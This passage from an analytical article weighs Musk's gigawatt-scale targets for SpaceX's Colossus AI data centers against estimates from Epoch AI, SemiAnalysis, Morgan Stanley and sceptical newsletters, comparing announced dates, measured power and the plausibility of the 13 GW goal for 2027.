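However, Cottier found that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If SpaceX's 1.7 GW doubled at that pace from September 2026, it would reach about 7.5 GW at the end of 2027. To get to 13 GW, it would have to double every five months. Even the seven-month pace would be hard to match in electric power, because some of the growth Cottier measured came from better chips rather than more power.

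### When did Colossus 2 reach a gigawatt?

Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 was running as the first gigawatt-scale training cluster. He said it would grow to 1.5 GW by April, according to Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world*.

Epoch AI disputed the claim on 19 January. Its analysts had estimated the site's cooling capacity from satellite images and concluded that the site couldn't run 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter. They expected it to reach 1 GW in May. Tom's Hardware's article on the analysis gave the cooling capacity as 350 MW in its headline and called Musk's announcement premature.

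xAI doesn't seem to have answered Epoch AI publicly. But SpaceX's prospectus, filed that spring, supports the analysts. It describes a first cluster at Colossus 2 with about 210 MW of compute and a second with 220 MW. Epoch AI thinks that only the first was running in January. Even if both had been, the site would have had 430 MW, less than half of what Musk claimed.

| Measure | When it reached 1 GW |
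| --- | --- |
| Nameplate compute, both Colossus sites together | By the end of March 2026 |
| Nameplate compute, Colossus 2 alone | Between April and June 2026 |
| Total site power, including cooling | Probably between April and June 2026 |
| IT power, by Epoch AI's estimate | Just short, at 946 MW in mid-June 2026 |

SpaceX doesn't report capacity for each site, so the second row subtracts about 0.3 GW for Colossus 1 from the company's total. The third row assumes that cooling and losses add as much as 40% to IT power on the hottest days, which is Epoch AI's usual allowance for builders other than the hyperscalers. By most measures, Musk was two and a half to five and a half months early. Epoch AI was slightly optimistic too, since its own log was still below 1 GW in June.

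Allowing for cooling also raises the electricity SpaceX would need for its 2027 target. Dividing 13 GW of nameplate compute by the 0.85 ratio gives 15.3 GW, which includes other computing equipment, such as storage and networking, but not cooling. On a hot day, the sites could need up to about 21 GW, well above the 15 GW Musk expects to have.

Musk missed the April target of 1.5 GW by more. Colossus 2 had about 0.7 GW of nameplate compute at the end of March and 1.4 GW at the end of September, so the target was at least five months too early.

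### Musk's other dates

Some parts of the Memphis project have run ahead of schedule. In 2025, the turbine rental company Solaris expected to have 1.1 GW of generators working for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. The Southaven plant alone passed 1.2 GW in July 2026, at least nine months earlier. Solaris's date was a supplier's forecast, not a promise from Musk, and some of the turbines may have come from other companies. Still, SpaceX can find generators much faster than its main supplier had planned.

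SpaceX may also beat its August forecast of just over 2 GW by the end of 2026, since it needed only another 0.3 GW after September to reach that.

Musk's forecasts for orbital data centers look much less reliable. In June, he said SpaceX was aiming for 1 GW of AI computing in orbit by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory*. That is earlier than the 2028 start in SpaceX's prospectus, and the satellite factory isn't due to start production until 2027.

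His revenue forecast has moved even faster. In August, he expected SpaceX's revenue to reach $1 trillion in 2030. By October, according to Cape Fear Advisors, he was talking about annualized revenue of $500 billion to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. SpaceX's third-quarter revenue was $58 billion annualized, so revenue would have to grow at least eightfold in little more than a year.

If Musk's plan for 2027 slipped by three to five months, as his dates for Colossus 2 did, SpaceX would end the year with about 9 to 10.5 GW. That estimate is probably too high, because Colossus 2 was delayed even though it was a single site with a power plant nearby, and a program spread over several states has more ways to fall behind.

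### What SemiAnalysis got right

Much of the evidence for SemiAnalysis's forecasting record comes from the firm itself. In the November article, Knuhtsen and colleagues list the firm's earlier successful forecasts about Musk's projects. A firm that sells forecasts has an incentive to publicize the accurate ones, so this list is a poor guide to how often it is wrong. SemiAnalysis says its main database, the *Datacenter Industry Model*, covers more than 6,000 facilities and draws on property records, permits and satellite images. Its buyers include hyperscalers, chip companies and investors.

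The September 2025 article called Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt Datacenter In The World". It was right about the scale, at a time when many people doubted that on-site gas turbines could power such a large project. It is less clear that Colossus 2 was first. Epoch AI's November ranking puts Amazon's site in New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 at 946 MW. But Epoch AI expects one in five of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the gap is too small to show which site was first. SpaceX's own count of installed chips puts Colossus 2 above a gigawatt by the end of June.

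Other details in that article have held up well. The analysts thought xAI would probably contract for more than 1.5 GW of turbines, and by July 2026 it had about 1.4 GW across its two power plants. They also suggested xAI might buy land in Mississippi near the Southaven plant, and Gun Range now stands there. They deserve only partial credit for that, because it was one of four options they listed for more space.

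On 23 June 2026, six weeks before Musk described his plans to investors, SemiAnalysis told subscribers about the large 2027 order and said that MiniHard was under construction. The firm evidently hears about SpaceX's intentions early, but its range of 5 to 10 GW was wide, with the top twice the bottom.

SemiAnalysis offers some evidence about its accuracy across the industry. In an article disputing reports that developers had cancelled half of the American data centers due in 2026, it said that its forecast of what hyperscalers in North America would build for themselves by the end of that year had moved by only about 1% in six months. Its forecast for data centers that other companies build and lease out had moved by less than 5%. It also says it has warned of delays, including one at Core Scientific, a developer that builds for the neocloud CoreWeave.

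A forecast that barely changes can still be wrong about how much capacity opens. The method works best for hyperscalers, whose buildings take so long to construct that most of those due within a year are already visible from above. SpaceX builds in about five months, so many of the buildings that would count toward 13 GW don't exist yet. For those, SemiAnalysis must rely on land purchases, orders and its opinion of Musk.

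### Other estimates for the end of 2027

Few independent forecasts of SpaceX's capacity at the end of 2027 are public. The closest is from Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley, the analyst who questioned Musk on the August call. According to Wang's *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center*, Jonas projects about 8 GW in 2028 and 16 GW by 2030, almost all of it on the ground. The 8 GW figure is 5 GW below Musk's target if it is for the start of 2028, and if it is for the end of that year, SpaceX would reach 13 GW more than a year late.

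This forecast is fairly optimistic by ordinary standards, since 8 GW is almost five times what SpaceX had in September. Wang, who is enthusiastic about SpaceX, agrees that the company can reach 8 GW but complains that the Morgan Stanley report makes several inconsistent assumptions about computing in orbit.

Epoch AI's figures are far lower because it counts only projects already under construction that have a good chance of being finished. It expects 1,531 MW at Colossus 2 in 2027, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the older site at 340 MW, about 1.9 GW in total. That total is better read as a minimum than as a forecast for the end of 2027. Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites came to about 1.3 GW in June, close to the 1.4 GW that SpaceX reported for the end of that month. But Epoch AI's November ranking still used the June figure for Colossus 2, even though SpaceX had reported another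 0.3 GW by then.

| Forecaster | SpaceX capacity | Date | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk | At least 13 GW | End of 2027 | Company plan, counted as installed GPUs |
| SemiAnalysis | 13 GW "possible", over 9 GW identified | End of 2027 | Sites, permits and supply-chain reports |
| Morgan Stanley | About 8 GW | 2028 | Broker's projection |
| Epoch AI | About 1.9 GW | 2027 | Projects it tracks at the two Colossus sites |

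The named sceptics mostly question the money and the customers, and don't offer their own capacity figure. Cape Fear Advisors calculate from SpaceX's own numbers that the 13 GW target would cost at least $225 billion in 2027. That is less than half of what SemiAnalysis's cost per gigawatt implies, but nearly three times the sum of the Apollo lease and a year of SpaceX's recent earnings.

The investment newsletter Beyond The Hype (2026) doubts that SpaceX has enough use for the AI compute in *SpaceX Tesla AI Buildout Looking Super Risky*. It estimates that Grok needs only a few hundred megawatts to answer its users, so nearly all the remaining capacity depends on outside customers paying unusually high prices. It expects Google to leave within weeks or months of October 2026 and Anthropic to leave sometime in 2027, and sees little chance of replacing them.

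The estimate for Grok doesn't cover training, which SpaceX says will take 440,000 Vera Rubin units by the middle of 2027. The newsletter also wrote before Musk raised his target to 13 GW. But its prediction about Google will soon be easy to check. If Google stays through the spring, the case for high rents will look stronger. If it leaves, SpaceX will have to find a new tenant for about 110,000 GPUs while trying to persuade lenders to finance millions more.
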